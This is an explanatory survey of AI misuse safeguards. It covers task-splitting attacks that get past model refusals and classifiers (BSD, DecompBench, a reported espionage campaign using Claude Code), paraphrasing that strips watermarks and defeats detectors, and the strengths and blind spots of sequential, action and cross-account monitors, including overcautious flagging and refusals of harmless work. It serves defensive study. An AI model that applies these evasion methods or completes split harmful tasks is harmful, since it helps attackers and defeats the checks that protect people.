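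If the free model solves 30 clues alone and 55 with the assistant's help, the uplift is 25 clues, even if someone reports the result as a rise from 2 to 55. For a fair comparison, the free model needs as many attempts alone as it gets with help, because retrying can also raise its score.

Uplift can also fall without any improvement in the filter. If a better free model solves 50 clues alone and 60 with help, the uplift is only 10 points. Anyone publishing an uplift figure therefore needs to name the weaker model.

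Testers often choose tasks by running the weaker model and keeping the ones it fails. Some of those failures are bad luck, so testers should run the weaker model again on the chosen tasks before calculating the uplift. Otherwise the baseline will be too low.

### Checking the combined answer

A tester can compare a crossword with the printed solution or run a program to see whether it works. Other tasks need an answer key written by experts. Many misuse tests instead grade answers with another model or a list of keywords, and both methods can give high scores to text that sounds expert but is wrong.

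Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, mainly found that training on a service's permitted answers can make another model better at tasks the service refuses. They also planted realistic mistakes in good technical answers to test how well two grading methods caught them. Counting expected technical terms caught 10.5% of the mistakes, while having a model compare each part of an answer with reference answers caught 50.9%.

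Human experts also judged which answer in each of 120 pairs was more useful. The keyword method agreed with them 75% of the time, hardly better than the 72% from always choosing the longer answer. The comparison method agreed 88% of the time. On harmless tasks, correct procedures from a chemistry journal contained about 40% of the expected keywords, while a strong model's answers contained 82%. The researchers had taken the keywords from strong models' answers, so the score partly measured whether an answer sounded like one of those models.

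### Measuring the cost of blocking

A tester also needs matched benign requests to measure how many harmless requests a filter refuses when it is set to stop split tasks. Suppose the newspaper collects 200 questions about words from readers who aren't doing the prize crossword. A new filter reduces the solved clues from 55 to 40, which lowers the uplift to 10 points, and refuses 12 of the 200 questions. A stricter filter refuses every question about a word, which reduces the uplift to zero but blocks all 200 questions. If the tester measured only the uplift, the stricter filter would look better.

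A false-positive rate measured on average traffic can hide this problem. If 1% of the assistant's users ask about words, a filter that blocks them all has a false-positive rate of only about 1%. In a real case, Kaunismaa and colleagues sent harmless chemistry requests to a demonstration system guarded by classifiers. It refused 99.92% of them, although its developers had reported a refusal rate of 26% on a standard set of chemistry questions.

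### What a rewording test has to measure

When testers reword a protected sentence, such as "The kettle goes on sale on 14 March", they have to check whether the filter still detects it and whether the new wording still contains the restricted content.

| Answer | Words shared with the protected sentence | Reveals the date? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The kettle goes on sale on 15 March. | 7 of 8 | No |
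| Shops will stock it from Pi Day. | 0 of 8 | Yes |

*Lexical matching* compares words or strings of characters, so it treats the sentence with the wrong date as a near copy and misses the one with the right date. *Semantic matching* uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how close the embeddings are. It can recognise a paraphrase that shares few words with the original, but changing a single digit barely changes the embedding, so it would probably also rate the sentence with the wrong date as closer.

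In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) checked whether numbers, names and quotations survived when 11 commercial tools reworded AI text to pass as human writing. Depending on the tool, at least one such detail was changed or dropped in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the changes were to quoted phrases, but the range was 11% to 58% when counting only numbers and names. Each tool had only 20 eligible documents, so the differences between tools are uncertain.

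A test that relied on embeddings could count a reworded answer as a leak even if the secret number had changed. But rewording can also leave facts intact. An open model that Wang and colleagues tested kept at least 97% of the numbers and names when it reworded US government texts. The tester has to check each reworded answer for the restricted fact.

### How watermarks respond to rewording

A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern that a service adds while the model writes. It can help the service recognise its own text later, but it doesn't block anything. In a common design, the service uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half at each step, and the model favours green words. Someone with the key can then count the green words.

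In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 will be green, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. A watermarked text with 140 green words is 5.7 standard deviations above that average, which almost never happens by chance.

Suppose someone replaces half the words at random. If the green half depends only on the key, about 70 of the 100 surviving words and 50 of the 100 new ones will be green. That total of 120 is 2.8 standard deviations above average, enough to flag the text at a false-positive rate of 1% but not at one in 100,000. If the green half also depends on the preceding word, a surviving word carries the pattern only if the word before it survives too, which happens for about 50 words. The expected total then falls to 110, or 1.4 standard deviations above average, and the check fails even at 1%.

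For a sentence-level watermark, the model writes several candidate sentences, and the service keeps one whose embedding, which represents its meaning, falls in a region that the key marks as green. Changing a few words may leave the sentence in the same region. But in most earlier designs the region depended on the preceding sentence or on the sentence's position, so reordering the sentences could destroy the pattern. *SAMark* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) made the region independent of both.

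They tested their design and ten earlier ones with a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows what percentage of watermarked texts four of the schemes detected in one set of tests, before and after the heavier of two kinds of paraphrase:

| Watermark | Unit | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SynthID, from Google | Word | 99.8% | 10.4% |
| KGW, the green-and-red design | Word | 100% | 34.4% |
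| PMark | Sentence | 98.0% | 57.5% |
| SAMark | Sentence | 98.0% | 88.1% |

SAMark's detection rate after the same paraphrase was 76.8% on a second set of texts. To get this improvement, the model generates about 47 tokens (words or parts of words) for each one it keeps, and writing takes about six times as long as with KGW.

*VOW* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a test that used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to paraphrase the texts. Most of the watermarks remained detectable when 30% of the eligible words were replaced with synonyms, but none was reliably detectable after a full paraphrase, and the detection rate for VOW's own watermark was below 10%. Versions that depended on four preceding words lost more of the pattern than versions that depended on one, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. The test didn't include SAMark, and Huo and colleagues used the older GPT-4.1-mini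 for their paraphrases, so SAMark's resistance to current models is still unknown.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports an even worse result. Paraphrasing removed SynthID's watermark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it, and removed two other watermarks every time. However, the detector had found SynthID in only 20% of the watermarked texts before paraphrasing. Huo and colleagues found it in over 99%, which suggests that the forensic study started with unusually weak watermarks.

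Summarising a text and then expanding the summary damages watermarks too. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested this on three kinds of watermark that a model adds by following instructions. Their detection AUCs fell from at least 0.99 to 0.76, 0.89 and 0.60. Two of the three fell further than they did after three rounds of paraphrasing.

Even a watermark that survived every paraphrase would protect only text, so a user could still read the kettle's secret launch date and tell a friend in their own words.

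### Detectors of AI writing

Some tools look for signs of AI writing without relying on a watermark. They are useless as output filters because a model writes all the answers, but researchers have tested them against paraphrasing more extensively than most other checks.

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a model called DIPPER to paraphrase whole paragraphs. With detection methods set to a 1% false-positive rate, paraphrasing reduced the detection rate of the detector DetectGPT from 70.3% to 4.6%, and that of a watermark from 100% to 57.2%. The original texts came from GPT-2, a model that was already old in 2023.

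These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tried DIPPER on nine detectors. Binoculars, one of the better ones, still caught 68% of AI texts after a paraphrase, down from 74%, again at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.935. The detection rate could fall while the AUC rose because paraphrasing made the AI texts' scores more alike. Fewer looked human, but fewer were also extreme enough to be flagged at a strict threshold. A service that can tolerate very few false alarms needs the detection rate at its own threshold, since the AUC here would have wrongly suggested that detection had improved.

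*Detecting the Machine* (2026) likewise found that light rewriting by a small model made AI text no harder to detect by AUC, probably because the rewriting model left its own patterns. Heavier rewriting reduced one detector's catch rate from 99.5% to 67.5%. Models trained to evade detection do so much better than DIPPER. Shill and Nandi cite one whose texts detectors caught an average of 0.1% of the time.

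*IdeaLens* (2026) describes a detector that examines the ideas in a text instead of its style. It wrongly flagged only one of 10,000 web pages from before ChatGPT, but paraphrasing still weakened the detector more than any other change tested.

Shill and Nandi's more important result is that some detectors flag harmless text because they react to alterations in it. Earlier tests usually altered only the AI writing and compared it with untouched human writing, but Shill and Nandi made the same alterations to both. One detector's AUC appeared to rise to 0.996 when only the AI texts were given a formatting change that readers can't see. When the human texts were changed too, its AUC was 0.576, and a threshold that had flagged 1% of the human texts flagged 98%. Cleaning up the formatting before the check brought the rate back to 1%.

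Wang and colleagues tested detectors on human originals and AI rewrites with the same content. Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between set answers, detected 57% of the AI rewrites at a false-positive rate of 5%, while four specialised detectors detected 5% to 20%. At a threshold of 0.5, however, Jev labelled 24% of the human originals as AI.

*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) takes the same precaution in testing a watermark. Paraphrasing reduced detection to 34.9% for one model and 57.0% for another. The check flagged at most 1.1% of innocent texts put through the same paraphraser, so the remaining detections are real evidence of the watermark.

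### Searching a store of past answers

Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence in which the service stores every answer it gives. When someone submits a suspicious text, the service searches the stored answers for a close match, so the defence doesn't depend on a hidden pattern.

At a 1% false-positive rate, a lexical search called BM25, which gives more weight to rare words, matched 95.2% of the most heavily paraphrased GPT-2 answers in a store of 9,000 answers from three models. A semantic search matched 75.4%. BM25 probably did better because the store held several answers to each question, which were close in meaning but still differed in their names and unusual words.

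With 15 million stored texts, the search found 97.3% of paraphrases based on books and 80.4% of those based on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia figure was 90.0% with a million texts, so accidental matches become more of a problem as the store grows. A popular service may produce 15 million answers in a day, so its store could soon be far larger than the one tested.

Short answers are harder to match. The search found fewer than a quarter of 20-token paraphrases and worked best on those of about 50 tokens or more, so it is more useful for detecting a copied article than a copied launch date. It also finds only the provider's own answers. Krishna and colleagues warn that a public search tool could expose private answers, even if it replied only yes or no. For example, someone who guessed the contents of a confidential letter could check whether the service had written it.

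### Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

Brown and colleagues built *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses* (BSD) to measure how much splitting helps with tasks that a service refuses. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice biology questions to make them harder and more harmful. They kept the questions whose answers several strong models agreed on, then removed those that the Claude models would answer and those that weaker models usually got right. The refusal check left 1,227 questions, and the final set had 50.

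A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, divided each question into parts, put them to a stronger model in up to 12 calls and chose an answer from the replies. In the version shown here, the small model had extra training on how to divide harmless questions. The table compares it with the best of four *jailbreaks*, which try to get a model to answer the full question despite its safeguards:

| Stronger model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the best jailbreak | Correct with splitting |
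| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks better than the other models but was still vulnerable to splitting, though it refused about half of the parts in the basic version of the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered most questions correctly when asked directly, so its high score is weak evidence of how well splitting works.

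Qwen's own score was close to random guessing, which would get 25% right if the questions had four options, like those in the original dataset. The uplift from GPT-5 is then about 26 points, roughly half the 49-point rise from asking GPT-5 directly. Brown and colleagues also checked whether splitting simply improves a model's reasoning. On questions the stronger model did not refuse, splitting worked less well than asking directly, so the gain on refused questions must come from getting past the refusals.

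The test has several weaknesses. With only 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points from the choice of questions alone, larger than the margins of about 2 points in the results. No expert wrote the answer key, so BSD would count a mistake shared by the strong models as correct. Choosing the right option is also easier than carrying out a task. Qwen2.5-7B, released in 2024, poorly represents the open models available now, although Brown and colleagues found similar uplift with stronger open models of the time. The uplift was smaller on a separate set of 15 cybersecurity questions, which models refused less often.

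BSD also tests whether a defender can detect the splitting. Llama Guard, a model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe, had an AUC of 0.60 on individual parts of split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of each raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. Detection also improved when the defender kept up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests and had a larger model, Llama-3-70B, read them together. The larger model's AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users, but precision, the share of flags that were correct, fell when harmful requests made up a smaller part of the history.

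The harmless examples in those detection tests were parts of biology questions that models normally answer. They are a better comparison than random conversations because the subject is the same. But a program wrote them, so the results don't show how often the monitor would flag a real biology student.

### DecompBench

Software agents can act as well as answer questions, which makes the result easier to check. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents working in a simulated company with databases, file storage and messaging. The tasks include data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records.

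The researchers designed the tasks to be divisible. For each of 101 template tasks, they drew a graph of the steps and the information each step needs from earlier ones, then filled in the steps with ordinary operations such as querying a database. GPT-4o then divided each finished task into an average of six parts. An agent received the parts in separate conversations, linked only by the changes that earlier steps had made in the company's systems.

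Automatic rules decided about three quarters of the checks, for example by looking for a particular database row. GPT-4o judged the rest and agreed with one of the researchers on 91% of a sample. Passing these checks is stronger evidence of success than a keyword score, because most of them test what the agent did rather than how it described its work.

Six of the seven agents refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given them whole, but refused at least one part in only 6% to 17% of the split tasks. They fully completed at most 2.8% of whole tasks, compared with 43% to 68% of split ones. The six included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the result isn't limited to old models. Those two completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, respectively, but this isn't a sign of better safeguards, because 68% to 97% of failures on split tasks across the seven agents came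 from mistakes in carrying out the work, not from refusals.

Separate safety classifiers rated about 97% of the individual parts as harmless. If each part had an independent 3% chance of being flagged, a classifier would flag at least one part in about 17% of six-part tasks (1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.17). Whether a flag stops the task depends on how the service responds and whether the user can try again.

DecompBench is less informative about uplift. Its weak baseline, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that no longer refuses requests, completed none of the 253 tasks. But Kothamasu and colleagues tested it only on whole tasks, and someone using that model could split them too. Qwen3-Coder-30B, another open model, completed 32% of the split tasks. Against that baseline, the other agents' uplift is 11 to 36 percentage points, rather than 43 to 68. One of those agents, GLM-5.3, is also an open model, so the advantage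 of using a closed service may be smaller still.

The main results also include no matched benign requests. A service that refused every request to copy a file would stop many of the split tasks, and the benchmark's scores would not measure how much that hindered ordinary office workers.

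## Monitoring a single conversation

In the DecompBench test, safety classifiers rated about 97% of the parts of harmful tasks as harmless because they read each part alone. If the parts arrive in one conversation, a monitor that reads them together has more evidence to use. Its designers have to decide which messages it reads, how often it produces a score, whether it rates the conversation's text or the model's actions, and what score makes the service intervene.

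### Reading an answer together with its request

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). To train them, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, and had a model generate examples of both. After every token, the answer classifier gave a new score predicting whether the full answer would be harmful, and the service stopped the answer once the score passed a threshold. Frequent scoring helps only if the service acts on it at once. In a test of an early version, a fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

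In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a single classifier that judges the answer together with its request. It initially needed about 50% more computing than the older pair, because a larger model had to read the answers. They reduced the computing with a *cascade*, in which a small check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a check that needs more computing. In the final version the first check is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity. It adds almost no computing, because the model has already done most of the calculation while writing its answer. The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the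 second check.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last vulnerability rate is based on a single discovery in about 198,000 attempts. In this comparison the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, far less than 0.38%, so most of the improvement in refusal rates between the two papers probably came from new training and a different threshold.

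Testers in these studies tried to get answers to questions that the service forbids outright, so their results provide little evidence about a task in which every part is permitted.

### The sequential monitor

Chen, Joshi and colleagues studied that kind of task in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, released in June 2025 and published at the ICLR conference in 2026. Their dataset, DecomposedHarm, has 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering models, and each task has a version split into harmless-looking steps. Splitting tasks this way succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

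Their monitor rereads all the user's requests each time a new one arrives and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. It makes each estimate afresh instead of adding to a running total, so the probability can fall as well as rise. When the probability passes a threshold, the monitor halts the conversation.

A small model with a carefully written prompt stopped 93% of the attacks. It did better than Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and cut costs by 90% and delays by half. It also remained effective when attackers mixed in many unrelated requests. Chen and colleagues call this kind of defence "surprisingly easy".

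The 93% is less impressive than it sounds, partly because, as Pramod and colleagues point out, a flag counts as a success if it comes at or before the request that makes the harmful goal achievable. A monitor that halted every conversation at the first request would score 100% on the harmful tasks, and its flaw would show up only in its results on the harmless ones.

### A running score

Suppose a member of the kettle's launch team uses an AI office assistant that can open files and send email. The launch date is confidential, but this person wants to leak it to a magazine and splits the job into five requests. A *purpose monitor* reads the whole conversation and rates the aim of the requests from 1 to 10. An *action monitor* reads the same text but rates only what the assistant is doing now.

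| What the request leads the assistant to do | Purpose score, on reading the request | Action score, when the assistant responds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. List the shops that will sell the kettle | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Open the launch plan | 2 | 2 |
| 3. Draft an article that gives the launch date | 6 | 4 |
| 4. Remove the "confidential" label from the plan | 8 | 7 |
| 5. Email the article to the magazine | 9 | 9 |

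With a threshold of 6, the purpose monitor flags the request for an article. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and a colleague preparing a press release for launch day might make the same request. The action monitor flags step 4, when the assistant first does something it shouldn't.

If the purpose monitor's threshold were raised to 9, it would not flag the conversation until the request to send the email. That would still prevent the leak, but the monitor would miss a more cautious leaker whose score peaked at 8.

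### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues introduced a way to measure this timing in October 2026. They built a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts, starting with 582 harmful and 583 harmless agent tasks from DecomposedHarm. These tasks contained only the user's requests, so an open model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's replies and made up its tool results. Some other transcripts mix harmless requests into the harmful ones, and others end in a refusal. Another 2,828 contain a *prompt injection*, an instruction planted in something the agent reads, such as an email telling it to move all of next week's meetings.

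In each harmful transcript, they mark three messages:

- *E*, where the agent first commits to anything harmful
- *O*, where it first commits to the overall goal
- *O*ₑₓₑ꜀, the first tool call at or after *O*, which carries out the goal

The *harm window* runs from the first of these commitments to the execution of the goal:

W = [E, Oₑₓₑ꜀].

In the kettle example, the window opens when the assistant says it will remove the label and closes when it sends the email. Drafting the article doesn't open the window, because an unsent draft harms nobody. If σₜ is the monitor's score at message t and θ is the threshold, the first flag comes at

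t* = min{t : σₜ ≥ θ},

and the monitor gets credit only if t* lies in W. Half of the windows for split tasks are 10 messages or shorter. For injections the median is 2, because the agent usually announces the planted task and then carries it out.

Claude Opus 5 labelled the message where each split-task window opens. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled 40 of the transcripts and picked the same message in 27, so the start of the window is partly a matter of judgement.

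### Rating the purpose or the action

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows four of them, with Gemma 4 as the monitor and false positives capped at 10%. The *quotation monitor* uses one call to pick out suspicious passages and another to score them.

| Monitor | Split tasks: AUC | Caught | First flag in window | Injections: AUC | Caught | First flag in window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
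| Single message | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 | 82% | 62% |
| Purpose | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 | – | – |
| Action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90% |

The purpose monitor here is Pramod and colleagues' own version of the sequential monitor. It is the best of the four at separating harmful split tasks from harmless ones, but barely better than guessing on injections. Chen and colleagues' prompts had the same weakness, with AUCs between 0.499 and 0.585 on injections.

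Every injection transcript contains the planted instruction, including the harmless ones, in which the agent ignores it, so a monitor that looks for a harmful purpose finds one either way. The purpose monitor gave its maximum score to 63% of the harmless transcripts, so any threshold that flagged anything would produce a false positive rate of at least 63%. Rating the agent's action instead lowered AUC by only 0.008 on split tasks, and it beat rating the purpose on injections for all nine monitor models that the researchers tested both ways.

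Mixing harmless requests into the split tasks changed Gemma's AUCs by at most 0.012, which supports Chen and colleagues' claim that unrelated requests don't impair such monitors much.

The threshold is a bigger obstacle to using these monitors in practice. Pramod and colleagues tested the single-message, purpose and action monitors against each of the two kinds of attack. When they lowered the cap on false positives from 10% to 2%, only one of the six combinations had a usable threshold. Too many harmless conversations had received the top score, and a threshold can't separate conversations with equal scores. Anthropic's classifiers achieve much lower false-positive rates with special training, though for a narrower set of forbidden topics.

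Rereading also takes more computation. In a conversation of 30 messages, a monitor that starts from the beginning each time reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages, compared with 30 if it reads each message once. A service can save some of this work by storing intermediate calculations. Asking the monitor to reason at length before scoring was a worse use of computation. With Qwen3.6 as the monitor, it produced 38 to 113 times as much text and slightly lowered the AUC for every prompt tested. With Gemma, it raised the AUC by at most 0.036.

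### Why the first flag comes early

The best monitor in the table placed its first flag inside the window in only half of the split tasks. Late flags were rare, so nearly all the other flags came too early. Of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message or looking up information about a target. Two were on actions that were already harmful, which means the label was late, and one was on a harmless step.

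Another problem with the purpose monitor is that it scores each request before the agent replies. It often flags the request that leads to the first harmful action, one message before the window opens. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, the share of first flags inside the window rose from 17% to 41%.

Thresholds also affect timing, since scores usually reach a low threshold sooner than a high one. For the table, Pramod and colleagues picked the threshold that gave each monitor its best timing on the test transcripts, but a real service has to choose one in advance. When they instead set the thresholds on separate harmless transcripts, the quotation monitor's share fell from 50% to 38%, and the action monitor's fell from 43% to 21%. The single-message monitor stayed at 33%, so the action monitor no longer beat it on timing.

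An early flag can still prevent the harm. Much of the apparent failure also depends on where the window starts, and starting it four messages earlier raises the quotation monitor's share to 63%. Someone who only wants to know whether the monitor stops attacks can reasonably care more about the 93% of attacks it catches. But early flags are based on steps that innocent people also take, and the false-positive rate among those people could be much higher than the 10% measured on ordinary tasks.

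### Flags on conversations the model refused

To test whether monitors respond to what the agent does, Pramod and colleagues copied 548 harmful transcripts up to the first harmful step and replaced that step with a refusal. The agent does nothing harmful in these copies, so any flag counts as a false positive.

With Gemma, the purpose monitor flagged 96% of these conversations, 88% before the refusal and 8% only once the agent refused. Refusals averaged between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 on nearly every model tested. A refusal usually mentions the concern, such as fraud, and this counts as confirmation for a monitor that checks for bad intentions. The flag may be correct about the user, but the agent has already declined to help.

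The action monitor gave Gemma's refusals the lowest possible score but still flagged 47% of the conversations because of the preparation that came before them. Such flags might help a service decide whom to watch, but they don't prevent any harm in the conversation, and they use up reviewers' time.

### Checking the answer before delivery

The danger in a conversation also depends on how much the model reveals. The outsider who knew that the kettle would launch two months after a trade fair could work out the launch month when the model gave the fair's date, but not if the model had refused to discuss dates. A monitor that reads only the requests cannot distinguish these two cases.

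Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built a monitor called TurnGate that reads the conversation and the model's draft answer, then decides whether to show that answer to the user. It is meant to block the first answer that would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful goal. To train it, they generated 8,000 harmful dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity, each labelled with the turn containing that answer, and 8,000 harmless ones that use similar technical language. They then fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on these dialogues.

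| Monitor | Reads answers | Harmless dialogues allowed | Harmful: blocked at the right turn | Blocked early | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential monitor (GPT-5.2) | No | 65% | 29% | 30% | 41% |
| Prompted monitor (GPT-5.2) | Yes | 83% | 14% | 7% | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B trained without turn labels | Yes | 61% | 28% | 63% | 9% |
| TurnGate | Yes | 83% | 41% | 41% | 18% |

Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor needs to read the answers, and the trade fair example shows why that should help. Their table supports the training method more strongly than it supports reading the answers. GPT-5.2 missed nearly twice as many harmful dialogues when it read the answers as when it read only the requests, although it also blocked fewer harmless ones. Labelling the exact turn clearly helped. Without those labels, the same small model blocked most harmful dialogues early and blocked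 39% of the harmless ones. The main results don't include a version of TurnGate trained on requests alone, which would have isolated the value of the answers.

TurnGate still blocks 17% of harmless dialogues, though these are harder to distinguish from misuse than ordinary traffic is. It is also less reliable against attackers who can change course after a block, of whom 26% succeeded within one round of five attempts and nearly 68% within five rounds. A version trained only on chemistry missed half of the harmful dialogues about cybersecurity.

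### Separating memory from judgement

Agents can work for hours and produce records far longer than these dialogues. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how longer records affect a monitor. They used recordings of an agent that reads its user's email to find out what she owes her friends, then pays them. They padded the recordings with irrelevant emails and file searches, in some cases to more than 50,000 tokens. They also made pairs of recordings that were identical except that the agent committed a violation in one of them, such as paying the wrong person.

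The main measure, the *suspicion gap*, is the average suspicion score (from 1 to 5) for recordings with a violation minus the average for those without one. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each recording all at once, the gap shrank to almost zero in the longest recordings because the model had become suspicious of harmless activity too.

Yang and colleagues divided the work between two model calls. The first writes a *ledger*, a neutral list of relevant facts, such as whom the user asked to pay and whom the agent paid. The second gives the score based only on the ledger. This kept the gap above 1.5 for most kinds of violation, even in the longest recordings. Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused to assess most recordings in which the agent split a forbidden payment into smaller ones, apparently mistaking the review for a request to help. Dividing the work also solved this problem, because the model accepted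 the neutral task of listing the payments.

Neutral wording can also hide a violation, as when a list of small payments looked too innocent to raise the score. The weakest model gained little from the ledger on harder violations. The comparison also favours the ledger, because the researchers told the model writing it which facts to record for each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor was told only to look for suspicious behaviour in general. A real service wouldn't know in advance which violation to expect.

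Pramod and colleagues' quotation monitor divides the work similarly but lacks that advantage, because its first call looks for anything suspicious. With Gemma, it caught split tasks as well as the action monitor did and had better timing, but with Qwen3.6 it caught 86% of them, while the action monitor caught 95%.

### Responding to a flag

A monitor can intervene in a conversation without ending it. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes TrajSafe, a monitor that can allow a request or choose from eleven interventions, including asking about the user's purpose, giving a less specific answer, steering the conversation towards something safer, and refusing.

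Early flags disrupt legitimate work less when the response to them is mild. If the office assistant asked who the kettle article was for, a colleague preparing a press release could explain and carry on. The leaker could give the same explanation, so the monitor would still have to check what the assistant does next.

All of this depends on the service keeping the whole conversation. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) tested monitoring on picture stories whose hateful meaning emerges only when someone reads the panels together. A monitor that judged the accumulated requests caught most of these stories with very few false alarms. But if the leaker in the kettle example asked for the article in one conversation and pasted it into another to have it emailed, the monitor would score the second conversation with no record of how the assistant came to write the article.

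## Monitoring across accounts

Attackers have already spread work across many conversations on a large scale. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty companies and government agencies. A handful of attempts succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, gave them to separate Claude agents and combined the results across sessions. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. At the peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second.

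Anthropic writes that the attack's "sustained nature" eventually triggered detection. The volume of requests presumably helped, so a slower campaign might have gone unnoticed for longer. Anthropic's investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they found them. Brown and colleagues describe this as "stitching evidence across separate agent sessions". An investigation that takes days can't block a request as it arrives.

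Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that criminals and lone individuals now also use this method to run attacks, and that anyone can download software that automates much of it.

### How the monitor works

In their 2026 study, Brown and colleagues built a monitor that looks for such campaigns while they are under way. It processes each request in four steps:

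1. An ordinary monitor reads the request with the conversation so far and scores it for suspicion from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a vector that captures its meaning.
3. The system compares this vector with the centre of each existing cluster of requests, which can come from any account. The request joins the closest cluster and shifts its centre slightly. If no cluster is close enough, it starts a new one.
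4. The cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious texts. If they provide enough evidence between them, a second model reads the new request together with the top entries and decides whether to allow it.

The second model also reads any request whose own score is high but not high enough for an outright refusal. Otherwise the evidence has to build up within the cluster. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the cluster's scores from highest to lowest, the second model reads the texts when

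s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > θ,

provided that each of the *k* scores is above a set minimum. Brown and colleagues chose the thresholds using separate data.

Suppose an ordinary monitor refuses a question about the kettle at a score of 0.8. The cross-account monitor adds the three highest scores in the cluster and calls the second model if the total exceeds 1.1 and each of the three scores is above 0.2.

| Account | Question | Own score | Total of the three highest |
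| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Has the company hired a hall in March? | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | How do I descale the kettle? | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | Which week do the adverts start? | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| D | When will the shops get their stock? | 0.5 | 1.2 |

None of the questions scores near 0.8, but D's question raises the total to 1.2, so the second model reads the questions from A, C and D together. It might well classify them as someone's attempt to piece together the launch date. But A, C and D could also be a caterer, a designer and a shop manager who have never met.

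### Why most users notice no delay

For most requests, the monitor only has to compute an embedding and compare it with the cluster centres. Suppose the service has stored 100,000 conversations in 1,000 clusters. Each new request then needs 1,000 comparisons, whereas comparing it with every stored conversation would take 100,000. Regrouping all the conversations from scratch could require comparing about five billion pairs.

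The second model is slow, but few requests reach it. In Brown and colleagues' tests, about 99% of requests took roughly as long as they would have with an ordinary monitor, and the delays mainly affected the remaining 1%.

### Results on simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues created attacks for the test by having a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, direct several GPT-5.2 agents on hard cybersecurity puzzles. Each agent saw only its own part. The weaker model solved none of ten puzzles alone and about 37% with the agents' help. The stronger GLM-5 solved 90% with or without their help.

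The researchers then hid 50 such attacks among benign conversations from public records of coding and web agents, with ten or a hundred benign conversations for each harmful one. They ran the test five times with different benign samples. The standard monitor in the table reads one conversation at a time.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
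| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, looser threshold | 85.0% | 9.01% |
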